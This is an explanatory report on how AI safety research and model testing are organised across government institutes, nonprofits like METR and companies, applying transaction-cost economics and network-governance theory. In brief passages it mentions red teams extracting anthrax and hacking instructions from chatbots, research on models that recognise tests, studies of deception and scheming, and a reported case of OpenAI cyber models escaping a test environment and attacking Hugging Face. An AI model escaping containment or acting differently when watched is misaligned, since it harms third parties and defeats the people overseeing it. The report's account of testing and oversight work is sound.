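# Organisational models for coordinating AI safety research across labs and academia

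## Who holds the people, models and authority that AI safety research needs

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their makers' intentions, and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train these models, while many of the people who study them work in universities, charities and government offices. A coordinating body sets or steers a shared programme of research or testing that others carry out at least in part. It can build in-house capacity, meaning its own staff, equipment and methods, which it can direct itself. It can also steer work at partner organisations that have their own staff and equipment.

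Suppose that a government wants to know, before release, whether a new model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The test needs:

- the model itself;
- enough computing power to run it many times;
- security specialists who know how real attacks work;
- test methods, which means tasks, software to run them and rules for scoring;
- secure premises and systems, since both the model and the results are worth stealing;
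- someone entitled to act on the result, for instance by holding back the release.

An AI company has nearly all of this and could run the test alone, but it would then be judging a product it wants to sell. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) therefore lists independence as well as expertise among the things an outside evaluator needs, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. Outside the companies, different organisations hold the six items.

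### The main bodies and their names

- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests leading models before and after release, does its own research and funds more elsewhere.
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, tests models for the US Commerce Department.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union to compare ways of testing, with the UK as coordinator.
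- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group for safety and standards. Its founders were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Li Jia, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.
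- The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is a planned self-regulator that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

Three of these bodies have dropped the word "safety" from their names, which makes older documents hard to follow. The British institute was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in 2026. The International Network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. The UK government explained the Network's change as a new focus on the science of measurement in a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations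 driven forward* (2025).

In July 2026 two people familiar with the American centre told the AI policy publication Transformer that, despite its new name, the centre was still testing frontier models as it had since the Biden administration created it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* identified money, authority and influence as the centre's real difficulties.

### Who has what

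AI companies own the models, and outsiders normally see an unreleased one only if its owner agrees. UK AISI has such access but no regulatory power to demand it. In the United States, leading companies voluntarily agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the centre that is now CAISSI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). METR, a private evaluator, has had some of the deepest access so far. For a risk report published in May 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies also gave it non-public information about their own use of those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented.

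The outside testers differ more in their access to computing power. UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. METR takes no money from AI companies but acknowledges using significant free tokens from them (tokens are the units of text a model processes, which customers normally pay for). That looks like a mild form of the operational dependence Anthropic warns against, since the companies could end the supply. Public computing facilities only partly solve this problem, because a closed model usually runs on its owner's servers.

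Skilled people are scarce in every sector outside the companies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that experts in model testing can easily earn more in private firms (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that her organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). Governments do have one advantage in cyber testing because they can draw on their security agencies. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI's interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

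Test methods are the easiest of the six to share. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations. METR has released Hawk, a platform for running evaluations on a very large scale in the cloud, whose intended users include at least one government unit. Universities contribute methods and the people they train, but they do not own frontier models and have no power to delay a release.

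Small organisations find it harder to maintain secure premises. In early May 2026 attackers began a sustained campaign against METR, apparently for financial gain and possibly to gain access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR (2026) disclosed that in the same period it had also accidentally exposed a way to query a database through one of its public web pages. An outside tester that holds a company's secrets therefore also becomes a target for the company's attackers. One way round this is for the tester to work on the company's premises. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes such an arrangement, known as embedded assessment, in which six METR employees have had office space, hardware and employee-like access at Anthropic since October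 2026.

A company can always act on a test result by delaying its own model. Governments can also intervene, but the office with legal power is often not the one that ran the test. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISSI, then called CAISI and part of the same department, had apparently tested one of them days before that model went offline. Yet its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, Transformer reported, and nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. In October a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason for moving three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA.

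The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has the authority to enforce the EU's AI Act. In 2024 it was the only institution of its kind with regulatory powers, according to the think tank CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. But Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, judges that the office lacks the capacity to enforce the Act's safety standards and that private nonprofits have stepped in to help. One of them, FAR.AI, is developing tests of whether models manipulate their users. Founders Pledge was raising money for these nonprofits, so it had a reason to emphasise the office's lack of capacity.

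### How large the institutes and evaluators are

UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, whom it recruited by working, by its own description, like a start-up inside government. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that AISI received £240 million from the British government in 2025, which would last three to four years at that rate. HM Treasury announced another £120 million in October 2026 (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

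CAISI is far smaller than UK AISI. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. The Associated Press put that at about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The ratios probably differ because Transformer also counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brought CAISI's money for the year to about $15 million. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

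Private evaluators have few staff but are no longer short of money. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR had about 30 people in April 2026. By August it had reported roughly $71 million in funding commitments from the preceding six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. That is seven times CAISSI's yearly appropriation, although donors may spread their commitments over several years. Public and private testing already overlap. UK AISI, a government institute, is one of METR's funders and pays for work it could in principle do in-house. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the EU AI Office.

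### Research, evaluation and audit

"Research", "evaluation" and "audit" are often used interchangeably, but they call for different relations between the organisations involved. Research is the search for knowledge that nobody yet has, such as how to measure a model's hacking skill when it may recognise that it is being tested. An evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, such as running a set of hacking tasks on one unreleased model and scoring the results. An audit checks a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and ends in a finding. For example, an auditor might check whether a company's safeguards against cyber misuse work as the company has told its customers.

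Nobody can know in advance what research will find, so it can make sense for several teams to try different approaches to the same question. A coordinating body can fund them, circulate their results and point them towards neglected problems without directing their weekly work. UK AISI's grants, which total more than £15 million, work this way. Too much central direction can rule out an approach before anyone knows whether it would have worked.

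Evaluation needs tighter coordination because the tester, the model and the computing power must all be available in the same few days or weeks before a release. Someone must also specify the procedure in enough detail for a second tester to repeat it. If two institutes give the same model different tools or numbers of attempts, their scores may differ.

Auditors need independence from the company they audit as well as access to it. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work in which outsiders rigorously check what a developer claims about safety and security, and measure its systems and conduct against the standards that apply. Their definition also requires the auditors to see a great deal of non-public information under secure conditions. Auditors need non-public information because public information rarely shows exactly how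 a test was run, or whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome result. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company. A model can do harm inside the company without ever being released, and a test of the released product would miss this. The auditor therefore needs to see how the company uses its models internally, how it protects them from theft and how its managers decide what is safe enough. Somebody other than the company should set the criteria, or the company could pass by choosing easy ones.

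Organisations can arrange any of this work in roughly three ways. In a market, one party buys a defined service from another and either can go elsewhere next time, as when the EU AI Office contracts with METR for technical advice. In a hierarchy, a superior can assign work and settle disputes by instruction, as a manager inside UK AISI can. In a network, legally separate organisations work together repeatedly, and no single superior can command them. The International Network is an example, since its coordinator cannot order the American or Japanese member to run a test. Each arrangement has a coordination cost, which is the time and money spent on agreeing, dividing, joining and checking work rather than doing it.

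### Who writes papers with whom

*What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science doctoral students, provides the best map of how the research side fits together. It covers 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and links every pair of co-authors. Papers with many authors would otherwise dominate the map, so each link from a paper with *n* authors has a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1). A two-author paper therefore produces one link of weight 1, while each link from a ten-author paper has a weight of 1/3.

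A second map shows the links between institutions. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, it adds a link of weight ln(1 + *ab*) between them. With ten authors, an even split gives ln 26, about 3.3, and a nine-to-one split gives ln 10, about 2.3. This weighting assumes that institutions have a stronger tie when several people from each work together than when one of them contributes a single guest author.

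Over 95 per cent of the authors belonged to one connected group, and so did over 95 per cent of the institutions. Elite universities ranked highest on eigenvector centrality, a measure that rises when an institution's partners are themselves well connected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked much lower on centrality, because their researchers wrote mostly with colleagues. Institutions showed almost no preference for partners in their own sector, scoring 0.087 on a measure where 1 would mean they worked only within it. The students compare the field to a trading zone, where separate institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while keeping their autonomy.

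A small set of people accounts for much of this exchange. Authors with more than one affiliation across the papers made up less than 10 per cent of the total but over 60 per cent of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. (Both figures can hold only if about 300 or fewer of the 1,815 authors lie above that percentile, well short of a quarter, which is possible if most authors connect nobody and tie at zero.) Most of these go-betweens had changed employers in mid-career, often between academia and industry, while a minority were students who took a first job at a company.

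The ranking may overstate the universities' role. The students picked the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, starting from landmark works and checking their choice against four expert reading lists. One reader pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with established mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers, and that similar programmes might bring the total to 400 or 500. Fellows may list the university where they are enrolled, and mentors the one that employs them, so some of the universities' apparent centrality could be due to the programmes. The students accepted that this was possible and planned to check it. Joint papers are also a poor guide to confidential testing, which can tie an evaluator closely to a company without producing a shared publication.

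The finding about go-betweens matters most for someone designing a coordinating body. A research programme gains from hiring people who have worked on both sides, because they know whom to call and what each side can deliver. For audits, however, Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for anyone who moves between industry and an auditing role. A body that does both research and audits would therefore have to welcome a company's former researchers into its research programme but make them wait before working on audits.

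## Deciding which work to do in-house and which to leave outside

A coordinating body that wants a model tested can use its own staff, hire a contractor or share the work with a partner. Economists call the choice between the first two "make or buy", and have mostly studied it among commercial firms. Much of their reasoning applies just as well to a government institute or a charity, because it concerns the time and money it takes to make agreements and keep them working.

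### Why organisations employ people

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. Economists at the time usually described the economy as a system coordinated by prices. If one trade pays better than another, workers move into it until the difference disappears. Coase pointed out that inside a firm, a worker normally changes departments because a manager orders it.

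Coase argued that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, negotiate a contract, and repeat both steps for the next purchase. An employer replaces these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits in return for pay. The contract needs to state only the limits. This is most useful to a buyer who knows they will need help but cannot yet say what kind. Coase therefore expected firms to appear where short contracts would work badly, and he thought this mattered more for services than for goods, whose main features a buyer can specify in advance.

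AI testing is hard to specify in advance. An institute may expect several important models next year without knowing when they will arrive or which of their abilities will cause concern. If it hired a testing firm, the two sides would have to guess at the work when they wrote the contract, or renegotiate it every few months. A manager can simply move in-house testers from one test to another.

Coase suggested that one enormous firm does not do everything because each extra activity becomes harder to manage, managers start putting people and equipment to poor use, and some people will accept less money to work somewhere small. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. Management costs rise faster when the activities differ from one another or take place far apart. An institute with one team of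 security specialists can probably add a second fairly cheaply, while a first team of biologists would need new equipment and safety rules, and its manager may not understand the work. A body therefore needs to decide separately for each kind of work whether to do it in-house.

### What makes outside work risky

Coase did not show how to tell high-cost transactions from low-cost ones. The economist Stanley Fischer complained in 1977 that, without this, people could invoke transaction costs to explain almost anything. Oliver Williamson, an American economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2009, spent much of his career working out how to distinguish the two.

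Williamson assumed that people cannot foresee everything, so any complex contract has gaps, and that some people will exploit those gaps. He called this behaviour opportunism, which *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979) defines as self-interest seeking with guile. He did not think everyone cheats, but the problem arises if some people do and a buyer has trouble identifying them beforehand. Both assumptions are necessary, because people with perfect foresight could write a complete contract, and people who never took advantage could promise to deal fairly with whatever came up.

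In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) he then described transactions by three properties:

- asset specificity, which is how much value an investment loses if its owner has to use it for a different customer or purpose;
- uncertainty, which is how likely the parties are to need changes that they could not write into the contract;
- frequency, which is how often the buyer needs the work.

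He gave asset specificity the most weight. Suppose an institute wants to know whether AI models could sabotage a power station, and five firms bid to build the test. The winner spends a year learning the institute's confidential attack scenarios and building a mock control room. When the contract comes up for renewal, the other four firms are a year behind, so the institute has no practical alternative. The winner also depends on the institute, because no other customer wants the control room. If a new model then requires a different test, both sides have to agree on the change, and each has a reason to hold out for better terms. If the institute had employed the team, a manager could have decided on the change.

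Uncertainty does little harm where the work is standard, because a dissatisfied buyer can go to another supplier. It becomes expensive when the parties depend on each other. Frequency matters because specialised arrangements are costly to set up, and a body that needs them once every two years may never recover the cost. Combining specificity with frequency gives Williamson's recommended arrangements, assuming a fair amount of uncertainty throughout:

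| | Standard work | Partly specialised work | Highly specialised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | Buy on the market | Contract, with an independent expert to settle disputes | Contract, with an independent expert to settle disputes |
| Recurrent | Buy on the market | Long-term partnership between separate organisations | Do it in-house |

The independent expert might resemble the architect in a building contract, who decides what the plans require when the client and the builder disagree.

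Doing work in-house has its own drawbacks. An outside supplier can spread its equipment and training over many customers, and it has a stronger incentive than salaried employees to work efficiently because it keeps what it saves. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson concluded that a large organisation cannot preserve an acquired team's incentives by promising to intervene only when that would help, because nothing enforces the promise. The owner controls the accounts and can shift the team's gains to itself. A larger organisation also gives people more scope for internal politics.

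The evidence for the theory is fairly good. Williamson reported that researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests by 2006 and that the results broadly supported it. He was assessing his own theory, but he relied on reviews by others. He also thought that policymakers used it too little when designing public bodies, which politicians often set up to meet immediate political needs. It is safer for a public research institute to treat the theory as a list of the right questions than as a formula that studies have confirmed for such organisations.

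### Networks and the problem of hybrids

In *Neither Market nor Hierarchy*, the sociologist Walter Powell (1990) argued that networks are a third workable way to organise economic activity, distinct from markets and hierarchies and based on repeated, reciprocal communication and exchange. He drew examples from craft and high-technology industries, regional economies and fields that large integrated firms had once dominated. *Forms of Economic Organization*, a P2P Foundation page, quotes him as saying that members of a network in essence agree to give up the right to pursue their own interests at one another's expense. The political scientist David Ronfeldt objects on the same page that people show this restraint in other kinds of organisation too. They do, but a network depends on it more because it has neither a boss nor a detailed contract to fall back on.

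Networks have their clearest advantage in sharing know-how, the skill that people pick up through practice and cannot fully write down. An experienced tester, for example, may sense which line of questioning will get a model to reveal dangerous information. Such knowledge is hard to price because a buyer cannot judge its worth before hearing it and has little reason to pay afterwards. Ordering employees to share it also works poorly, since a manager cannot tell what they have left out. *Market, Hierarchy, and Trust* similarly concludes from economic and organisational theory that prices and authority handle knowledge less well than trust does. People share know-how more readily when they expect to learn something in return, which is more likely if they will be working together again.

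Some exchanges between UK AISI and the companies already work this way. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. He told The New York Times (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026) that the companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. This makes the product safer and lets the testers learn which defences hold.

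The main objection to this scheme is that most real arrangements are mixtures. Franchises, joint ventures and research alliances combine contracts, shared management and personal trust, so a choice between making and buying describes few of them. Williamson came to accept much of this, and Ménard (2021) traces the change in *Hybrids*. In 1975 Williamson regarded intermediate forms as unstable and inefficient in the long run. By 1985 he thought they were much more common than he had assumed, and he guessed that transactions were spread fairly evenly between the two extremes. In *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991), he treated the hybrid as a third generic form alongside market and hierarchy, with its own methods of coordination and control.

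He therefore replied by adding a category, the hybrid, and keeping the criteria. Ménard is sympathetic but finds the original description of hybrids thin, because it mostly rated them as middling on everything, with fairly strong incentives, some administration and a fairly flexible contract. Later research offers a more useful account, in which the partners in a hybrid keep legal control of their most important assets but pool some others, along with the right to make decisions about them. Neither partner can change the joint work alone, and no superior can order a change.

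Testing a model before release fits this account closely. The test requires some access to the company's model and some of the government's secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. Neither side will sell what it holds, and the two cannot merge. They can still cooperate on the test while keeping their own resources and disagreeing about almost everything else.

Adding a category makes the theory easier to defend, since an arrangement that is neither a market nor a hierarchy no longer counts against it. The criteria still help a body decide whether to tighten or loosen control. It should tighten control if work becomes more specialised, more frequent and harder to plan, and can loosen it if the work becomes routine. Williamson would still want a partnership to have safeguards, such as an agreed procedure for disputes, while Powell would put more weight on give and take. A sensible body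 would use both, particularly at the beginning, when the partners have no history to rely on.

### Four tasks a coordinating body might face

Applied to AI safety work, the criteria give these starting points:

| Task | Specialised to the body? | How often? | Easy to specify and check? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine benchmark runs | No | Often | Yes | Buy |
| Biological-weapons test | Yes | Rarely | Only with secret knowledge | Borrow government specialists |
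| Long-term alignment theory | No | Continuously | No | Fund a network |
| Urgent incident inquiry | Partly | Rarely and without warning | No | Small in-house team, with partners on call |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Any competent firm can run one, and the buyer can check the result by repeating part of it. The firm can also spread the cost of its software over many customers. But some benchmarks lose their value if AI companies see the questions, because the companies could then train their models on the answers. A coordinating body should be reluctant to give those to a contractor that also sells services to AI companies. Writing a new benchmark is closer to research than running an existing one.

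The biological-weapons test is rare and specialised, so under Williamson's table it should be contracted out, with an independent expert to settle disputes. But secrecy rules out most contractors. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A small body also cannot keep a full team of biologists for two tests a year. It could instead borrow specialists who already work for the state, for example in a defence laboratory, and employ one or two people who can frame the question and understand the answer.

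How rare such a test is depends on the organisation. UK AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, all of which were fixed before release. With that many models to test, a permanent team makes sense. Some of the skill also carries over to other risks. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, and the red team has also broken through safeguards against hacking, so the same people have plenty of work between biological tests.

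Alignment theory studies, often mathematically, how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend. The body can leave most of this work in universities and pay for it with grants, as UK AISI does. Coase's argument seems to favour hiring the theorists, because nobody can specify the work in advance, but the power to give instructions is valuable only if the manager knows which ones to give. Here the manager knows the answer no better than the theorist. Asset specificity is also low, because a theorist's knowledge is useful to many employers. The body still needs a few people of its own who can tell a promising proposal from a weak one.

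An incident inquiry has to start quickly. CEPA describes how OpenAI's new cybersecurity models escaped from a closed test environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a digital library that developers use. An investigator would want to get the logs before anyone deleted them and interview people before they settled on a shared story. Williamson counted timing as a form of asset specificity, and it matters here because an investigator who becomes available a week later can't replace one who was available at the time. Such incidents may be too rare to justify a standing team of investigators, but a body that negotiates a contract only after an incident will lose days and pay whatever the contractor asks. It is better to employ a small team that runs ordinary evaluations in quiet periods, and to agree rates, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules with outside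 specialists beforehand.

### A break-even example

Simple arithmetic can show roughly how much work justifies an in-house team. All the figures in this example are invented. A specialist team costs £600,000 a year. An outside engagement costs £80,000, and the body spends another £20,000 on arranging the contract and checking the result. If it needs *n* engagements a year, buying costs £100,000 × *n*, and the two options cost the same when

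*n* = 600,000 ÷ (80,000 + 20,000) = 6.

A body that needs four engagements a year saves £200,000 by buying them rather than employing a team. If it needs nine, employing the team saves £300,000, provided the team can handle all nine.

Three complications lower the break-even point. For urgent work, the contractor charges £150,000 a year to keep people available. For secret work, vetting and a secure room cost about the same under either option, but supervising outsiders adds £25,000 to each engagement. Finally, someone has to judge what the contractor delivers. Suppose this takes two permanent specialists, who cost £200,000 a year but save half of the £20,000 the body was spending on each engagement.

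| Situation | Yearly cost of buying *n* engagements | Costs meet at |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | £100,000 × *n* | 6 |
| Urgent work | £150,000 + £100,000 × *n* | 4.5 |
| Secret work | £125,000 × *n* | 4.8 |
| Permanent staff to judge results | £200,000 + £90,000 × *n* | 4.4 |
| All three | £350,000 + £115,000 × *n* | 2.2 |

With all three complications, the in-house team is cheaper from the third engagement onwards. If secrecy law forbids the body to show the material to any contractor, the work can only be done in-house, whatever the cost.

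A budget is most likely to leave out the staff who judge results. A testing firm knows better than its client how hard it tried to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Williamson compared problems of this kind to the used-car market, where the seller knows much more than the buyer. If the firm reports that it found no dangerous behaviour, the model may be safe or the firm may have stopped early, and only someone who has done similar work is likely to know which. A body that buys all its work from outside gradually loses such people, and the loss does not appear in any single year's accounts.

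Other considerations favour buying. A body that hires a team for eight engagements but needs only three pays £200,000 for each, and it cannot shrink a team as easily as it can stop placing orders. The example also assumes that the team is already in place and ready to work, but recruiting scarce specialists could take a year. The body seldom has to choose between doing all the work in-house and buying all of it. Once it employs two specialists to judge results, it could have them run the most sensitive tests and buy the rest, or expand to a full team for only £400,000 more.

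### How the British institute built its own staff

In 2023 the British government could buy few outside evaluations of the most advanced AI models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained at the time that only a few private organisations were doing this work. Most evaluations took place inside the AI companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. The department also wanted expertise within government, since it believed that governments could regulate AI well only if they understood the technology better than they did then. In-house staff who could answer ministers' questions would have served that aim better than purchased test reports.

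Governments often find it hard to do specialised work themselves. Williamson noticed that they contract out many defence projects that his theory would put in-house, partly because they are poor at running production. Pay is an obvious difficulty for an AI institute. Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that many had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some of them described the job as a government "tour of duty". At £145,000 each, four people would take up £580,000 of the £600,000 in the invented example, leaving £20,000 for pensions, equipment and everything else. A real team of any size would therefore need more engagements to pay for itself.

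The newspaper put the institute's staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million, which is probably a total for several years because the institute's annual budget is £66 million. Even with this money, the institute relies on people who accept much less than they could earn elsewhere, and another country might not find as many people willing to do so. The phrase "tour of duty" also suggests that some intend to leave after a few years, taking their know-how with them.

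The institute recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and the AI companies themselves, including Google DeepMind. CEPA reports that this helped the institute win the companies' trust, but it also created conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining. He called the decision to sell expensive. Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4 billion to a possible $900 billion.

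In-house staff have allowed UK AISI to test models quickly and often. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The testing may have taken longer than six days, since the institute could have had the model before the announcement. Its red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

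It is harder to say how much of this success comes from employing the testers directly. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that it did well because it had early political support, freedom to operate, money and talented people. A founder is likely to speak well of the design, but only some of these advantages depend on who employs the staff. METR, for example, has had deep access to the companies' models as a private organisation. Government employment most clearly adds secret knowledge and a close relationship with the security agencies. But The New York Times found that the companies still do not tell the institute how they train their models.

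The institute has also depended on outside partners from the start. Its 2023 plan was to run some evaluations alone and others with external organisations, and to focus its own research on questions that universities and companies could not or would not take up. It intended to build on existing British bodies, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, for work on AI's effects on society. Specialist evaluators have since appeared, such as METR, which tests whether models can copy themselves and operate without human help, and Apollo Research, a London start-up that studies deception and scheming. UK AISI is therefore a hybrid with an unusually large in-house core.

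### How the American institute authorised Scale AI

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called, authorised Scale AI to test models on its behalf. Scale, a San Francisco company that mainly supplies data for training AI models, was the first outside evaluator the institute authorised, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale's research laboratory would design the tests together, and these might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding. Scale would run them for any developer who volunteered. Developers could test a model once and, if they wished, share the results with AI safety institutes around the world.

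Scale's stated reasons closely match the theory. Without outside testers, it argued, governments would have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive and would probably still not meet demand. Until then the institute had worked only with large companies, having signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Scale offered the same service to developers of any size. Tests of mathematics and coding belong on the "buy" side of Williamson's table because they are standard and frequent, and one supplier can serve many customers. Scale had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but Brundage and colleagues also advise against relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed. They suggest that an auditing organisation without the necessary range of skills subcontract or join a consortium.

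The terms had two weaknesses for the institute. Sharing results was voluntary, so a developer could keep a worrying result from the government, even though an institute that wants early warning of dangerous abilities needs those results most. Scale also earned most of its income from providing training data and helping companies manage their models, so it could end up testing its own customers. The agreement's limited subjects reduced this danger, since a flattering score in mathematics does less harm than a flattering score on biological weapons.

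Scale AI promised more details within weeks and hoped to set up similar programmes with other members of the International Network. Neither its announcement nor FedScoop's report gives a price, an end date or the number of models to be tested. The agreement is therefore good evidence of why an institute might delegate, but not of whether delegation worked. CEPA reports that in 2026 the American government was still running some evaluations itself, through the Commerce Department's centre and, from June, through a separate classified process.

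In his Nobel lecture, Williamson proposed comparing an arrangement only with alternatives that someone could actually put in place, and counting the cost of the change. By that standard, it would be unfair to judge the American choice by whether the British institute is better. With about $10 million a year, the American institute could not have hired 100 specialists, so its real alternatives were to test a few models from large companies or to find someone else to test the rest. Focusing on the most dangerous abilities in-house and leaving routine tests to a contractor was therefore reasonable.

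This division is risky because people learn to design good tests partly by running them. If Scale's staff did all the testing, they would gain the know-how, and the institute would find it harder to replace them or question their results when the agreement came up for renewal. An institute in that position could protect itself by having its own staff repeat a sample of the tests and by authorising a second evaluator early, while other firms can still catch up.

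## Choosing who governs the network

Once a body leaves work with outside partners, somebody has to make the decisions that affect all of them, such as which models to test first, who may join, and what happens when two members disagree. Networks have no manager to make these decisions, as a hierarchy does. People who study networks sometimes avoid the subject of governance because formal control seems to contradict voluntary cooperation. In *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), the organisation scholars Provan and Kenis argued that a network with a common goal still needs some form of governance. They described three forms and tried to predict when each would work.

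### The three forms

Under shared governance, the members run the network themselves, more or less as equals, often through regular meetings of their representatives. Under a lead organisation, one member coordinates the main activities and makes the key decisions while still doing the same kind of work as the others. In community health networks, the lead organisation is often a hospital. A network administrative organisation is a separate body that exists only to run the network. The members may set it up, or a government may impose it. It can be one person or an office with a director, staff and board. Provan and Kenis mention two networks of wood-processing firms in which every member was a business but a nonprofit office did the governing.

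The difference between a lead organisation and an administrative organisation is clearest when there is money to divide. If five testing institutes share a grant and one of them leads, that institute decides who gets the money while wanting some of it for its own tests. An administrative organisation has no tests to fund, so the institutes have less reason to distrust it. However, its salaries come out of the same grant, and its staff may know less about testing.

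Provan and Kenis expected the right form to depend on four conditions:

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for network-level skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse, centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Network administrative organisation | Moderately widespread | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

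Trust matters here in terms of how many members trust one another, and that trust need not be deep. A lead organisation can govern a network in which few members trust one another, because each member deals mainly with the leader. An administrative organisation needs more widespread trust, because the members have to supervise its staff together.

Organisations can agree on goals without trusting each other. Two AI companies may both want a common test for biological-weapons risk, yet each may fear that the other will use the preparations to learn about its next model. Provan and Kenis warn that organisations with similar purposes can find it harder to share information because they compete. Where members agree only partly, a lead organisation can settle questions for them, although according to the theory such networks may not last. If members agree on almost nothing, a network may have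 little point.

Network-level skills, such as raising money, checking quality and resolving disputes, serve the whole group. A network needs them more when its members depend heavily on each other's work or face strong outside demands. For example, a funder that wants a single answer about progress will struggle to get one from eight equal partners.

### Why size matters

A network of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. If every member deals only with a separate hub, the network needs *n* links, or *n* − 1 if the hub is one of the members.

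| Members | Possible pairs | Links to a separate hub |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |
| 280 | 39,060 | 280 |

The network in the last row is about as large as the American institute's research consortium became. Doubling the members roughly quadruples the pairs, because relationships increase with the square of membership, not exponentially as Provan and Kenis write. They expect shared governance to work best with fewer than six to eight organisations. They took that limit from research on small groups of people, and they think a network with widespread trust could exceed it.

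Members can avoid pairwise talks by meeting together, but in a large group each member has little time to speak. In a one-hour meeting, each of ten members gets six minutes, while each of 280 gets less than 13 seconds. A hub still needs paid staff to do the coordinating. If one officer can look after 20 members, a network of 280 needs 14 officers.

Counting links also exaggerates how much communication a hub saves. A hub can replace the links that members need to govern the network, but two institutes testing the same model will still have to talk to each other about the test.

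### Three tensions

Each form also tends to favour one side of three conflicts that every network faces:

| Tension | Shared governance | Lead organisation | Network administrative organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency against inclusion | Inclusion | Efficiency | More balanced, leaning towards efficiency |
| Internal against external legitimacy | Internal | External | Both, but one after the other |
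| Flexibility against stability | Flexibility | Stability | Stability |

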